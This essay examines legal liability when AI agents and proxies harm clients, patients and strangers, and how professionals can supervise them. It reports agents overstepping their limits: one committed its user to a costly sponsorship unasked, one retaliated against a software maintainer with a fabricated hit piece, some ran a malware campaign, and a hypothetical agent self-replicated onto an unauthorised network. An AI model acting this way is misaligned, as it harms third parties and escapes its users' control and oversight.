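In early 2026 Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed that Heyneman would pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. He said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) uses this case to argue that courts should look for the step at which an agent departed from what its user had authorised, and then decide whose job it was to prevent that step.

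For Yao, liability depends on how the person and the system were working together at the time. If the person directed every step, as with a text editor, Yao would apply ordinary product liability. Heyneman set a goal and left the agent to choose the means, which Yao compares to hiring an independent contractor. People usually aren't liable for a contractor's methods if they neither controlled nor approved them. Liability may therefore fall on the company that let the agent make large commitments without a spending cap or a request for confirmation. Heyneman would share that liability if he had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to sign contracts.

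The roles are reversed when a person acts on the AI's advice. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers in New York filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Yao would put most of the blame on the lawyers if the system had labelled the citations as unverified, but the developer might be liable for negligent misrepresentation if the system had presented them as real cases it had looked up.

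Sometimes an agent drops the user's goal and pursues one that nobody gave it. Yao compares this to a "frolic", the old legal term for an employee going off on his own business, for which his employer isn't liable. The user would not be liable, and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design.

A court would sort a step into one of these groups by reading the agent's log, a timestamped record of its instructions, actions and approvals. It would check whether a person had set a goal, whether the recorded steps connect that goal to the harmful act, and whether the act was within the agent's permissions. It would also check whether the agent asked for confirmation before doing anything irreversible, legally significant or likely to affect outsiders. Yao would require developers to build in these confirmation requests, show how certain the system is and where its information comes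 from, check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep logs that nobody can alter without detection.

The company most likely to be sued often keeps the log. Yao would let courts hold missing or selective records against whoever controlled them, or make that party prove it was not at fault. Berz, in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, finds support for this in existing medical cases, where courts may draw an adverse inference if a party fails to preserve or disclose information it controls.

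The comparison with a contractor is the weakest part of the scheme for professionals. A human contractor can be sued, and a lawyer who hires one to work on a client's case doesn't normally escape her own duty to the client. Treating the proxy as a contractor also gives her a reason to stay ignorant of its methods, which is the danger Oliver saw in tying liability to control. Yao's exception for blanket authority only partly deals with this, because a lawyer can be careless about her settings without knowingly granting any authority.

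### What doctors and hospitals want

The American Medical Association (AMA) also wants liability to follow control. According to Nashville Medical News, an older AMA policy aims to use liability to motivate whoever is best placed to know an AI system's risks and prevent harm. Under the policy, developers of autonomous systems that screen, diagnose or treat patients must accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses, and anyone who requires doctors to use an AI system must take on all applicable liability.

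In October 2026 the AMA set out separate responsibilities for doctors, developers and the organisations that deploy clinical AI. It argues that nobody should expect doctors to stand between the AI and the patient when so much of the AI's development and use is outside their control, according to Vaidya (2026) in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. In the same framework, the AMA objects to vendors' indemnification clauses, which make one party to a contract cover the other's losses, as Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*.

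Bettelheim reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (2026) that the AMA went further in November, calling for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants AI companies to disclose their products' limitations and carry adequate insurance. One of its examples is a system that makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results, which the doctor may be unable to check.

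This argument is good for doctors who have to use a system they can't inspect, but less persuasive for a doctor who chose a proxy and set its limits herself. In June 2026 the AMA also adopted policies under which AI should assist doctors and remain under their oversight. If doctors are to oversee AI, they can't disclaim all control over it, and shielding them from liability for every intended use would protect even a doctor who never exercised the oversight that the AMA says is essential. The AMA's version of the principle leaves doctors with little liability, which is unsurprising because the AMA represents them.

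Hospitals are having a similar argument with the companies that make the most advanced models. Brian Anderson heads the Coalition for Health AI, which includes health systems and technology companies. He described a "standoff" over who will control AI agents and be responsible for them (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). Anderson said that in most states the health care provider is liable today if an AI tool harms a patient. Hospitals fear that an agent could act outside their protected systems and expose patients' records, and that clinicians may not know why it did so. Anderson thought companies might come to accept shared liability, and mentioned Doctronic's malpractice insurance as a possible sign.

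Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how their systems perform, Bettelheim reports. AdvaMed, which represents medical device makers, wants federal regulators to avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Both sides would find control useful in practice, but it would weaken their position in court. An AI laboratory that can change an agent overnight should accept more responsibility for what the agent does afterward, and a hospital that insists on setting the agent's permissions should accept more responsibility for what those permissions allow.

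Contracts can obscure who had control. Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over software that screened patients for heart abnormalities. The developer wasn't held liable, because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Such a term is fair if the doctor can check the result. If a proxy answers patients while the doctor sleeps, a similar clause would formally assign her decisions she had no chance to make.

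### The lost claim under two of these approaches

Under Yao's framework, a court would start with the log of the proxy's exchange with the man. The lawyer had given the proxy the goal of answering enquiries, and sending an engagement letter is a recognisable way of pursuing that goal, though an unauthorised one. The letter had legal consequences and nobody confirmed it, so much of the responsibility would fall on the supplier for omitting a confirmation step. If the supplier had provided one and the lawyer had switched it off after a specific warning, she would bear more of the responsibility.

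The wrong deadline is different because the man acted on the AI's advice. Yao expects a professional to check such advice, but a dismissed employee can't be expected to know employment law. If the proxy stated the date without a source or any sign of doubt, the supplier would struggle to blame him for believing it. If the log showed that the date came from the lawyer's outdated memo, she would be at fault too.

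The AMA's position is about doctors, but suppose a legislature applied it to lawyers. The proxy was advising the man by itself, so the supplier would be liable for the wrong date. The lawyer had used the proxy as intended and would be protected. Switching off the confirmation step might not change this if the supplier had sold unattended replies as a normal use of the product. If she had worked for a firm that required her to use the proxy, the firm would be liable as well.

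The two approaches differ most clearly in the case of the old memo. Yao's would let a court charge part of the loss to the lawyer because she could have removed the memo. The AMA's general principle also supports holding her responsible, but the protection the AMA wants for intended use could excuse her. Yao's approach is fairer on these facts and gives both sides a reason to be careful. It is also slower and more expensive, because someone has to obtain the log and explain it to a judge.

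### Does responsibility make people more careful?

The economic argument assumes that people take more care when they must answer for the result. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested a similar idea in China. They randomly assigned 105 licensed doctors to four groups and excluded nine who failed attention checks, which left 24 in each group. Every doctor diagnosed ten written cases, adapted from the national medical licensing exam, and rated their confidence. ChatGPT then gave its diagnosis and reasons, and doctors whose diagnosis differed could change it.

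One group read that doctors bore full responsibility, and another read that responsibility was shared equally. In the "dynamic" group, the system raised the doctor's responsibility when the doctor and the AI disagreed. The control group received no message about responsibility. Liu and Wu scored accuracy from 0 to 1 and measured the gap between the doctors' confidence and their accuracy, where a smaller gap is better.

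| Group | Accuracy of final diagnosis | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.592 | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | 0.596 | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 0.496 | 0.383 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 0.717 | 0.040 |

The dynamic group got about seven in ten cases right, compared with six in ten in the control group, and the difference is probably not due to chance. Telling doctors they were fully responsible made almost no difference. The equal group was less accurate than the control group, which could be due to chance, but its confidence gap was much larger, which probably isn't. Doctors in both the equal and dynamic groups changed their diagnoses more often than the others, so the dynamic group seems to have been better than the equal group at judging when to follow the AI.

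These results count against the expectation that full responsibility makes professionals more careful, and against splitting responsibility equally by default. But nobody in the experiment could be sued, and no patient could be hurt. The study shows how doctors react to on-screen messages about responsibility, and they may react quite differently to a liability rule. The dynamic group may have done better simply because a well-timed prompt made them think again, and Liu and Wu warn that doctors might start to ignore such prompts over time. The confidence result needs particular caution because, with only ten cases per doctor, luck alone can easily move a doctor's accuracy by 0.1.

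The experiment is most relevant to proxies that draft replies for a professional to approve. The lawyer in the invented case never saw the wrong date, so she could not disagree with it.

### Paying the client first

Dividing responsibility lets each defendant blame the others. Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School warned, in remarks reported by Medical Brief, that the parties to a medical AI case may blame one another and may have contracts that shift liability between them. Patients could also struggle to learn how the product works or to prove that it caused the harm. In the man's case, the lawyer would blame the supplier's design, the supplier would blame her memos and the underlying model, and the model developer would reply that it never offered a guide to filing deadlines. Each might be partly right, and the man could spend much of his $200,000 on experts to work out their shares of the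 blame.

The usual reply is to compensate him first and let the defendants argue about shares afterwards. Under joint and several liability, a claimant can collect the whole loss from any defendant who is legally responsible for it. Suppose a court finds the lawyer 30% responsible, the supplier 60% and the model developer 10%. The man can collect all $200,000 from the lawyer, who can then claim $120,000 from the supplier and $20,000 from the developer, a step called contribution. If the supplier has gone bankrupt, the other defendants bear its share and the man is still paid in full.

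Courts can also excuse him from proving who did what. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a man woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and couldn't know which of the doctors and nurses had caused it. The Supreme Court of California held that everyone who had been in charge of him while he was unconscious had to give an explanation. The man with the lost claim likewise couldn't see what was happening inside the proxy, even though he was awake.

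Joint liability can be harsh on a defendant who did little wrong. A model developer that was 10% responsible might pay everything because it has the most money. Partly for this reason, many American states have limited or abolished joint liability since the 1980s. California keeps it for economic losses like the man's. English law still applies it to defendants who cause the same damage, and the new European directive applies it to companies liable for the same defective product.

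It also works only among parties who are each liable to the claimant. Because the man lost only money, a court may well decide that the supplier and the model developer owed him no duty. He could then recover only from the lawyer, however small her share of the blame. She generally couldn't claim contribution from the companies either, since they would normally have to be liable to him as well. She would have to rely on whatever her contract with the supplier lets her recover.

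## The view that no one may really answer, and proposals to hold the AI itself to account

A court can divide the man's loss among the lawyer, the supplier and the model developer only if at least one of them did something wrong and he can find out who. Some philosophers and lawyers doubt that this will always be so. Some worry that nobody will be at fault, others that many people will contribute to the harm but none of them enough to answer for it, and others that someone will be blamed only because she was closest to the harm. These problems are easy to confuse, but they need different remedies. Compulsory insurance would compensate a client when nobody was at fault, but it would not help a professional who loses her licence because of a company's mistake.

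### When everyone was careful

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the responsibility gap in a 2004 article. He argued that we hold people responsible for machines because people control them. The maker knows what the machine will do, and the operator decides when it does it. People lose some of that control when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, because nobody wrote the rules it now follows and its maker may be unable, even in principle, to predict what it will do. It would be unjust, he argued, to blame the maker for something she couldn't control. Matthias thought society could either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or acknowledge that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

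Suppose the employment lawyer had removed her old memos, the supplier's software had checked every date against a current table, and the model had passed every test its developer could think of. Suppose also that the man happened to describe his dismissal in a way that led the proxy to apply the time limit for a different kind of claim. If the lawyer, the supplier and the developer had all taken reasonable care, he would lose an ordinary negligence case against any of them.

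The usual reply is that somebody chose to use an unpredictable system, and this choice was the fault. The lawyer couldn't have known the proxy would get this date wrong, but she knew such systems make odd mistakes, and she used one to deal with people who would rely on it. The law already treats some activities this way. For example, someone who keeps a tiger is liable for the injuries it causes, however strong the cage was.

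That doesn't mean the lawyer did wrong, though. A surgeon who warns all her patients about a complication isn't at fault just because one in a hundred suffers it. If the proxy gets fewer dates wrong than a human assistant, and most people who write in at night would otherwise get no answer before their deadlines pass, using it may have been sensible. The law could still make the lawyer pay because she runs the risk, as it does with a tiger's keeper, whether or not anyone thinks badly of her. That would close the gap in compensation but leave Matthias's gap in blame. The gap in blame isn't always a problem, since nobody deserves blame for some losses, such as a house burned down by lightning.

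People may not accept this so calmly when the harm comes from a machine with an owner. John Danaher, another philosopher, warned in 2016 of a "retribution gap", in which people who have been harmed want to punish someone but nobody deserves it. They may then pick a scapegoat.

### Too many hands

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in the 1990s. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987 because of software errors, missing safety devices and poor handling of the first complaints.

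Here people did make mistakes, but they were small. Suppose the lawyer skipped her morning review once, an engineer at the supplier put off updating the table of dates for a week, and the model developer had tested the model on few questions about employment law. If any of them had acted differently, the man would have filed in time. Yet none of these lapses seems serious enough to justify charging someone $200,000.

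The law handles this problem better than moral philosophy does. A company answers for its staff, so it rarely matters to the claimant which engineer was late. Joint and several liability also helps the claimant, but only against defendants who each breached their own duty. A court generally can't add together three lapses, each too slight to count as negligence, and hold someone liable for the total. The problem therefore remains mainly where the people involved work for separate businesses, as they do with most proxies.

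### Blaming the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in a 2019 article that people who work with automated systems can serve as "moral crumple zones". They absorb the blame to protect the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. The autopilot had disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at cruising altitude, which they had little practice doing. Many accounts blamed the pilots and said much less about how automation had left them unprepared.

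The British Post Office scandal is a starker example, although the software wasn't AI. From 1999 Post Office branches used an accounting program called Horizon, which sometimes showed shortfalls that didn't exist. The subpostmasters who ran the branches couldn't inspect the program, but the Post Office held them responsible for the missing money. Courts convicted more than 900 of them, often of theft or false accounting. In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon's bugs could cause such shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions by statute.

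Many people suffered for Horizon's errors, but this wasn't accountability, which should make the people whose conduct led to the harm explain it, repair it and stop it happening again. Each conviction instead seemed to confirm that the software worked, and the bugs went on harming new people.

Elish's idea doesn't excuse every operator, since operators can be careless too. An operator's responsibility depends on whether she could have prevented the harm with the time, information and controls she actually had.

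### An attack with no name behind it

An injured person may never reach these questions, because he may not know whose agent harmed him. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a graph-drawing program downloaded about 130 million times a month. In February 2026, an AI agent under the name MJ Rathbun proposed a change to its code. He closed the request because the project requires a human who understands each change. Shambaugh (2026) recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent then searched for information about him and published a post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as fact. About a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side.

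The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own computers, so no central company could shut it down. Its operator also switched between models from several providers, so none of them could see everything the agent did.

The operator came forward anonymously after about six days. The operator called the project a "social experiment" and denied telling the agent to attack Shambaugh or reading the post before it went out. Most of the operator's messages to the agent were five to ten words long, such as "you respond, dont ask me". A file that set the agent's personality described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to back down. The agent could edit this file, and the operator didn't know when some of the lines had appeared.

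Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the post without direction, 20% that the operator directed it, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an AI. One reason is that the agent was active for 59 hours straight and published the attack eight hours in. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the agent's account on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, became inactive. He had found clues to the operator's location but kept them to himself because he didn't want to start a witch hunt.

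Someone was at fault in this case. Even by the operator's own account, a person gave a combative agent access to the internet, told it not to ask questions, and left it running for six days after it had attacked a stranger. The problem was finding that person. American courts let people sue an unknown "John Doe" and demand account records from a website, but this costs money and may lead only to a throwaway email address.

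The outcome was different when the news site Ars Technica covered the story that week with quotations from Shambaugh that an AI had made up. The site withdrew the article, and its reporter apologised and took responsibility. Shambaugh saw this as the system working, because readers knew whom to be unhappy with.

Tracing agents can be slow even when they belong to a large company. In May 2026, according to researchers, a hacking campaign flooded the code repository RubyGems with malicious software. In September, Johnson (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed its agents were behind the campaign (*Researchers say OpenAI agents were behind May hacking campaign targeting RubyGems*).

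### Tying each agent to a person

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) define "thin" identity as a link between each thing an AI agent does and some human who can answer for it. They imagine a man in 2030 who lets his AI speed up his home internet. The AI makes 17 copies of itself, which bring in models from other companies. Three months later, the FBI tells him that his network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

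People also have a reason to make tracing harder, even if they mean well, because anyone whose agent might cause harm is safer if nobody can connect it to them. Arbel and colleagues compare the solution to the rules that make banks check who their customers are. Shambaugh wants something similar that online platforms would have a duty to enforce. A register alone wouldn't have caught his attacker, who could have stayed off it, but GitHub could have refused to let an unregistered agent post.

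Registration is more useful when combined with compulsory insurance, as it is for cars. In Britain, motor insurers fund a body that compensates people injured by untraced drivers. Under a 2018 British statute, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the injured person first and then tries to recover the money from whoever was at fault. A similar scheme for AI proxies, if it covered financial losses, would pay the man without his having to prove that anyone was careless.

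Insurers would find it harder to price cover for wrong legal advice from AI agents than for car crashes, because they have a century of data on crashes and very little on such advice. Crashes also mostly happen one at a time, while one bad update could make thousands of agents give the same wrong deadline at once.

### Making the agent itself bear the consequences

Arbel and colleagues argue that even perfect tracing would leave some harm that no one answers for. The person behind an agent may be abroad, dead or unable to pay. She may also have been careful and still not prevented the harm, since nobody can check every decision an agent makes without losing the benefit of having one. They compare this to a Wal-Mart employee who murders someone. The law may hold the company liable if it could have prevented the murder, but it also punishes the murderer, who knew of the plan and could simply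 have chosen not to carry it out.

They therefore want the law to give AI agents reasons of their own to behave, whether or not the agents are conscious. This requires "thick" identity, which means sorting AIs into lasting units with coherent goals so that a penalty falls on the one that caused the harm. Their proposed unit is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and be taken to court, and it could act only through a secure digital certificate. Its human owners would be on record. The AIs running it would need its money to buy computing power, which they need to pursue any goal, so the prospect of paying damages should make them take precautions. Badly run A-corps would lose their resources and disappear.

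The plan depends on AIs having goals stable enough for losing money to matter to them. That may be plausible for a system that runs a business for months, but it is much less plausible for a lawyer's proxy, whose computing she pays for and which may have no long-term project that a fine would disrupt. An A-corp might not help the man either. Its owners might answer only for harm they could reasonably have averted, and if it held $5,000, he might collect only that much. Lawmakers could require it to hold more capital or buy insurance, but then most of his protection would come from the insurance.

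The main objection to any form of legal personhood for AI is that people could use it to shed their own liability. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to look at registration, compulsory insurance and, in the long run, a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against that status. By 2020 the Parliament had dropped personhood but still wanted operators of high-risk AI to carry insurance.

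Several American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI, including Idaho in 2022 and North Dakota in 2023. Utah's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI, land, plants or the weather. In April 2026, Tennessee passed a law that excludes AI, software and machines from the meaning of "person" in its code, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849*. Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2, and its sponsor wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI", according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). A Kentucky legislator has proposed a law that would deny AI personhood and also stop people from using AI to shield themselves from criminal liability, according to *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026).

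These laws stop people and companies from shifting liability to the AI itself, but they don't ensure that anyone answers for the harm. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* argues that they do nothing to sharpen companies' accountability, because the law can already hold several parties responsible for the same harm. Utah, for example, refuses to treat AI as a person but has also agreed not to discipline Doctronic's doctors merely for being named on prescriptions that the company's AI renewed. A ban on personhood also doesn't change what agents do. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) points out that, whatever their legal status, agents can already act in ways that would be civil or criminal wrongs if a human did the same.

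### What AB 316 leaves open

California's AB 316 takes a more direct approach by removing the defence that the AI acted autonomously, without addressing what an AI is. Under the rule, now in the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, the lawyer, the supplier and the model developer would all lose that defence.

The defence may have been of little use to defendants. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no example of a defendant who had succeeded with it, and cited Air Canada as one that had tried. Business groups worried that the bill would also exclude evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The final text therefore lets defendants present other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

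These exceptions leave most of the gaps open. The supplier can't blame the proxy for the wrong date, but it can say that nobody could have foreseen the mistake, which is close to Matthias's argument. The supplier, the lawyer and the model developer can still blame one another. The man must still prove every part of his case, including that the defendant had a duty to protect him from financial loss. The statute also doesn't give him anyone to sue if he can't identify a defendant himself.

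### When the proxy carries a licensed person's name

The man is better off than Shambaugh in one important way, because he knows whose name was on the message. A lawyer has to register before she can practise, and anyone can look her up, so a proxy in her name comes with much of the identification that Arbel and colleagues want for AI agents generally. But if a fraudster put a real lawyer's name on his own proxy, she wouldn't be bound by the forgery, and the man would have to find out who the fraudster was.

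Her name also makes the problem of many hands less serious for him. He can claim against her first and leave her to argue with the supplier about whose lapse mattered most. But he still needs a legal ground for making her pay, and the responsibility gap Matthias described can remain if a court judges only how careful she was with the proxy and not the advice itself.

In 2015, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens argued that a person of sufficiently high standing could agree in advance to answer for what an autonomous weapon did, even though she couldn't control everything it did. A professional who puts her name on an AI proxy comes close to making that promise, and her clients have good reason to take it seriously.

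The danger is that a licensed person who is easy to find also makes a good crumple zone, since the supplier would be happy for the client and the bar to hold only her responsible. Whether that is unfair depends largely on how she came to have the proxy. The employment lawyer chose hers, could limit what it did and kept the fees it brought in, so it seems fair that she should answer to the man, even if the supplier should then reimburse her. But an associate's firm may have put her name on a proxy that she didn't choose and couldn't configure, and given her no time to read what it sent. Her position would then be much closer to that of a subpostmaster whose screen showed a shortfall.

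## Whether a professional can really supervise the proxy

Whether the employment lawyer deserves blame for the wrong deadline depends largely on whether she could have stopped it. The bars assume she could have, by supervising the proxy. If supervision works, it is fair to hold her responsible, and doing so gives lawyers a reason to supervise well. If it doesn't, disciplining her won't protect the next client, because the next lawyer won't be able to catch the mistake either.

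Compensation is partly a separate question from supervision, since strict liability applies whether or not care would have helped. A lawyer who expects to pay for every mistake may also choose not to use a proxy at all. But the bars' requirement that lawyers make reasonable efforts only makes sense if some efforts change what the proxy does.

### Checking the answer or checking every step

California's attempt to write rules for AI exposed this problem. The first draft, published in March 2026 in the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), included a new comment on the duty of competence that would have required lawyers to independently review and verify any AI-generated output.

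Stephens (2026) argued in *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI* that this wording fails for agents on either reading of "output". An agent answering an opponent's brief plans the job, searches for cases, corrects itself and writes a draft, making many small decisions that the lawyer never sees. If "output" means only the finished draft, she may miss errors made on the way. If it includes every intermediate decision, she has to redo the work herself, so the agent saves her none. Stephens works for Steno, which sells services to litigators, so he has an interest in lighter rules, but the dilemma doesn't depend on that.

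Suppose, in a variation on the lost claim, that the man told the proxy he was 58 and had lost his job a week after reporting a safety hazard. Under federal law, a worker punished for reporting a hazard has 30 days to complain to the workplace safety regulator, while someone with an age discrimination claim usually has at least 180. The proxy addressed only the age claim and told him he had 180 days. A lawyer who read only the reply would see a correct deadline for an age claim. To catch the error, she would have to read his message too and notice the hazard report.

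That is still far less work than retracing everything the software did. The second half of the dilemma is therefore weaker for a proxy that answers enquiries than for an agent that spends hours on a brief. A lawyer can read a short exchange in a couple of minutes, which is less time than she would need to write the reply herself. But if she checks everything first, she loses speed, including the ability to answer people at night.

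California's committee had already changed its wording three weeks before Stephens's article appeared. In the June draft, the State Bar of California proposed that lawyers exercise professional judgment over "all aspects" of their use of technology, including inputs and outputs. This covers the overlooked hazard but makes the other half of the dilemma worse. Morris (2026), in *Supplemental Public Comment on COPRAC’s June 2026 Modified AI Rule Proposals*, warned the committee that the wording, read literally, could require lawyers to reconstruct hidden computations that none of them can meaningfully inspect. Morris, a Los Angeles lawyer writing in his own capacity, would limit the duty to "material" aspects. The amount of review would depend on how much the system does by itself, whether its sources can be traced, whether anyone outside the firm will rely on the result, and how much harm a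 mistake would do.

"Material" is vague, but lawyers make such judgments constantly. Morris's version also covers harm done without a false sentence, for instance when a system leaves out the one record that decides a case. *Who supervises the system?* (Meyers and Adler, 2026) makes a similar point in saying that lawyers must now supervise "a system of delegated decisions" and not just an answer.

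### What California has adopted

California has not adopted the amendments. The State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page lists them as open for comment until January 12, 2027, after earlier rounds that closed in May and August 2026. The state Supreme Court would still have to approve them.

The legislature moved faster, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed a bill on lawyers' use of generative AI on September 30, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Under the statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026) reproduces, a lawyer may not delegate the practice of law to generative AI. She must take "reasonable steps" to verify what it produces and to correct errors in any material she uses. The rule is stricter for court papers, where a lawyer responsible for the filing must personally verify every citation. *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026)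 describes an alert in which the law firm Holland & Knight pointed out that this also covers citations from a paralegal or an old brief.

The statute thus sets two levels of checking, neither of which expressly requires a lawyer to retrace an agent's steps. It also doesn't define delegation. Holland & Knight thinks a reasonable reading would let AI help with research, drafting and correspondence while the lawyer remains responsible for the legal judgment. It is hard to extend that reading to a proxy that tells a stranger overnight when to file, with no lawyer involved. From January, a California lawyer whose proxy does this may be breaking a statute as well as ignoring her bar's guidance, even if she reads all the exchanges the next morning.

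### Limits, approvals, samples and logs

Most replies to the dilemma start from the idea that reading is only one way to supervise. A lawyer can also decide beforehand what the agent is able to do. The National Law Review's *From Human-in-the-Loop to Human-at-the-Helm* (2026), an article by the legal software company Filevine, compares an agent to a building foreman who must pour a foundation by Friday. The concrete truck can't come until Monday, so he hires another crew at a 50% premium without asking. His instructions were sound, but nobody had limited what he could spend.

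Limits on what the proxy can do, such as blocking its access to the lawyer's outgoing mail, are the only form of supervision that works while she is asleep. They also have to cover any agents the proxy creates, since the Oregon State Bar notes that an agent with a goal can create others without human input. Withholding access is more reliable than giving written instructions, which a model sometimes fails to follow. Limits are better at preventing actions than errors, because a lawyer can stop the proxy from sending any letters but can't block only the wrong dates in them.

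The lawyer can require approval for messages that matter. Filevine recommends that no agent email a client, an opponent or the court until a person clicks to release the message. Morris would expect approval before filings, advice, irreversible actions and other material communications outside the firm. Almost everything a client-facing proxy does is a communication outside the firm, so the lawyer has to decide which messages need her approval. "Your appointment is at ten" can go out without it. "You have until Wednesday to file" should wait, because if the date is wrong, the man could miss the real deadline, and correcting the message later wouldn't undo that. At night the proxy could take down his facts, warn him that some deadlines are very short, and promise a lawyer's answer by nine. Waiting would be worse for him than getting a correct answer immediately, but much better than getting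 a wrong one.

Sampling means reading some of the messages, usually after they have been sent. Logs record what the agent did, so that someone can investigate a mistake or confirm that the agent stayed within its limits. Filevine wants lawyers to save an agent's reasoning logs in the client's file for high-stakes tasks. Morris is more cautious and doesn't want a general duty to preserve every prompt. A model's written reasoning is not a complete record of how it reached its result, so reasoning logs are weaker evidence than they seem. Plain records of events are more dependable. They can show that the proxy opened a nine-year-old memo at 11:42 p.m. and sent the letter two minutes later without approval.

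The professions' rules accept some of these methods more readily than others. In its existing guidance, the State Bar of California tells lawyers to limit what agents can reach, to monitor them, and to reassess them periodically because updates change how they behave. The guidance doesn't specifically require logs. Approval is the best established method, and several bars require it for some or all of an agent's actions. Sampling has the least support in the United States. California's guidance leaves lawyers responsible for reviewing and approving "all outputs, decisions, advice, and filings", which seems to rule out sampling for legal advice. English law is more open to sampling, at least where the delegate is human and the work is routine, and Doctronic's agreement with Utah eventually moves to it.

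### Three hundred messages a day

A hypothetical example illustrates the choice between full review and sampling. Suppose a practice's proxy sends 300 messages a day, and 1% of them, or three a day, contain a serious error. A reviewer needs two minutes to check each message and catches 70% of the errors in the messages she reads.

Reading every message takes her ten hours. On average, she catches 2.1 of the day's three errors and misses 0.9. If she reads a random 10%, she spends one hour on 30 messages, which contain 0.3 errors on average. She then catches an average of 0.21 errors and misses the other 2.79.

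She could also choose which messages to read. Suppose a filter picks out those that give a date, quote a fee or promise something, and that these make up 15% of the total but contain 80% of the serious errors. She would then read 45 messages containing 2.4 serious errors.

| What the reviewer reads | Hours a day | Errors caught a day | Errors missed a day | Errors missed in 20 working days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
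| Every message | 10 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 18 |
| A random 10% | 1 | 0.21 | 2.79 | about 56 |
| The riskiest 15% | 1.5 | 1.68 | 1.32 | about 26 |

Full review takes 10 hours, which is more than one person's working day, and 18 serious errors a month still get through. But if a lawyer would need six minutes to write each reply, writing all 300 would take 30 hours, so a practice that checks everything still saves 20. Stephens's claim that thorough checking removes the benefit of an agent is true if the lawyer retraces every step the agent took, but not if they only read every message.

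Random sampling can show how often the proxy goes wrong, but it does almost nothing to protect any particular client. Suppose an overnight update raises the error rate from 1% to 5%. The reviewer's daily sample of 30 now contains 1.5 errors on average, and her chance of catching at least one on the first day rises from about 19% to about 66%. After a few days she would probably realise that something had changed and could switch the proxy off, but by then dozens of people might have had bad advice.

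The third method looks best for a practice with limited time, but it depends on the filter catching risky messages. A message that wrongly tells someone he has no claim may contain no date, fee or promise, so it would go out unread. A sensible lawyer would hold flagged messages for approval and read a random sample of the rest to find out what the filter misses.

All of this measures how many errors reviewers catch, but catching an error doesn't always prevent harm. A reviewer who finds one the next morning still has to reach the client in time.

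### How well people check AI's work

The 70% in this example may be too high. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept an automated system's output and stop looking for evidence against it. Most experiments on automation bias in professionals involve doctors.

Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, tested something close to a proxy that drafts replies. They asked 20 practising primary care doctors to answer simulated patient messages with the help of AI drafts, and planted errors in four of the drafts. On average the doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors, and they sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. If the reviewer in the example did no better, she would catch one serious error a day and miss two, even after spending her ten hours.

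Training in the use of AI doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of such training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases with advice from a language model. For half the doctors, chosen at random, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases. These doctors' diagnostic accuracy averaged 73%, compared with 85% for those who received sound advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

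Both studies were small, and the doctors might have been more careful if real patients had been at risk. The researchers planted the errors, so later improvements in models don't make the results obsolete. Better models may even make errors harder to catch by making them rarer. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target object missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reading legal messages is a different task, but a reviewer who has just approved 99 good replies will probably be less suspicious of the hundredth.

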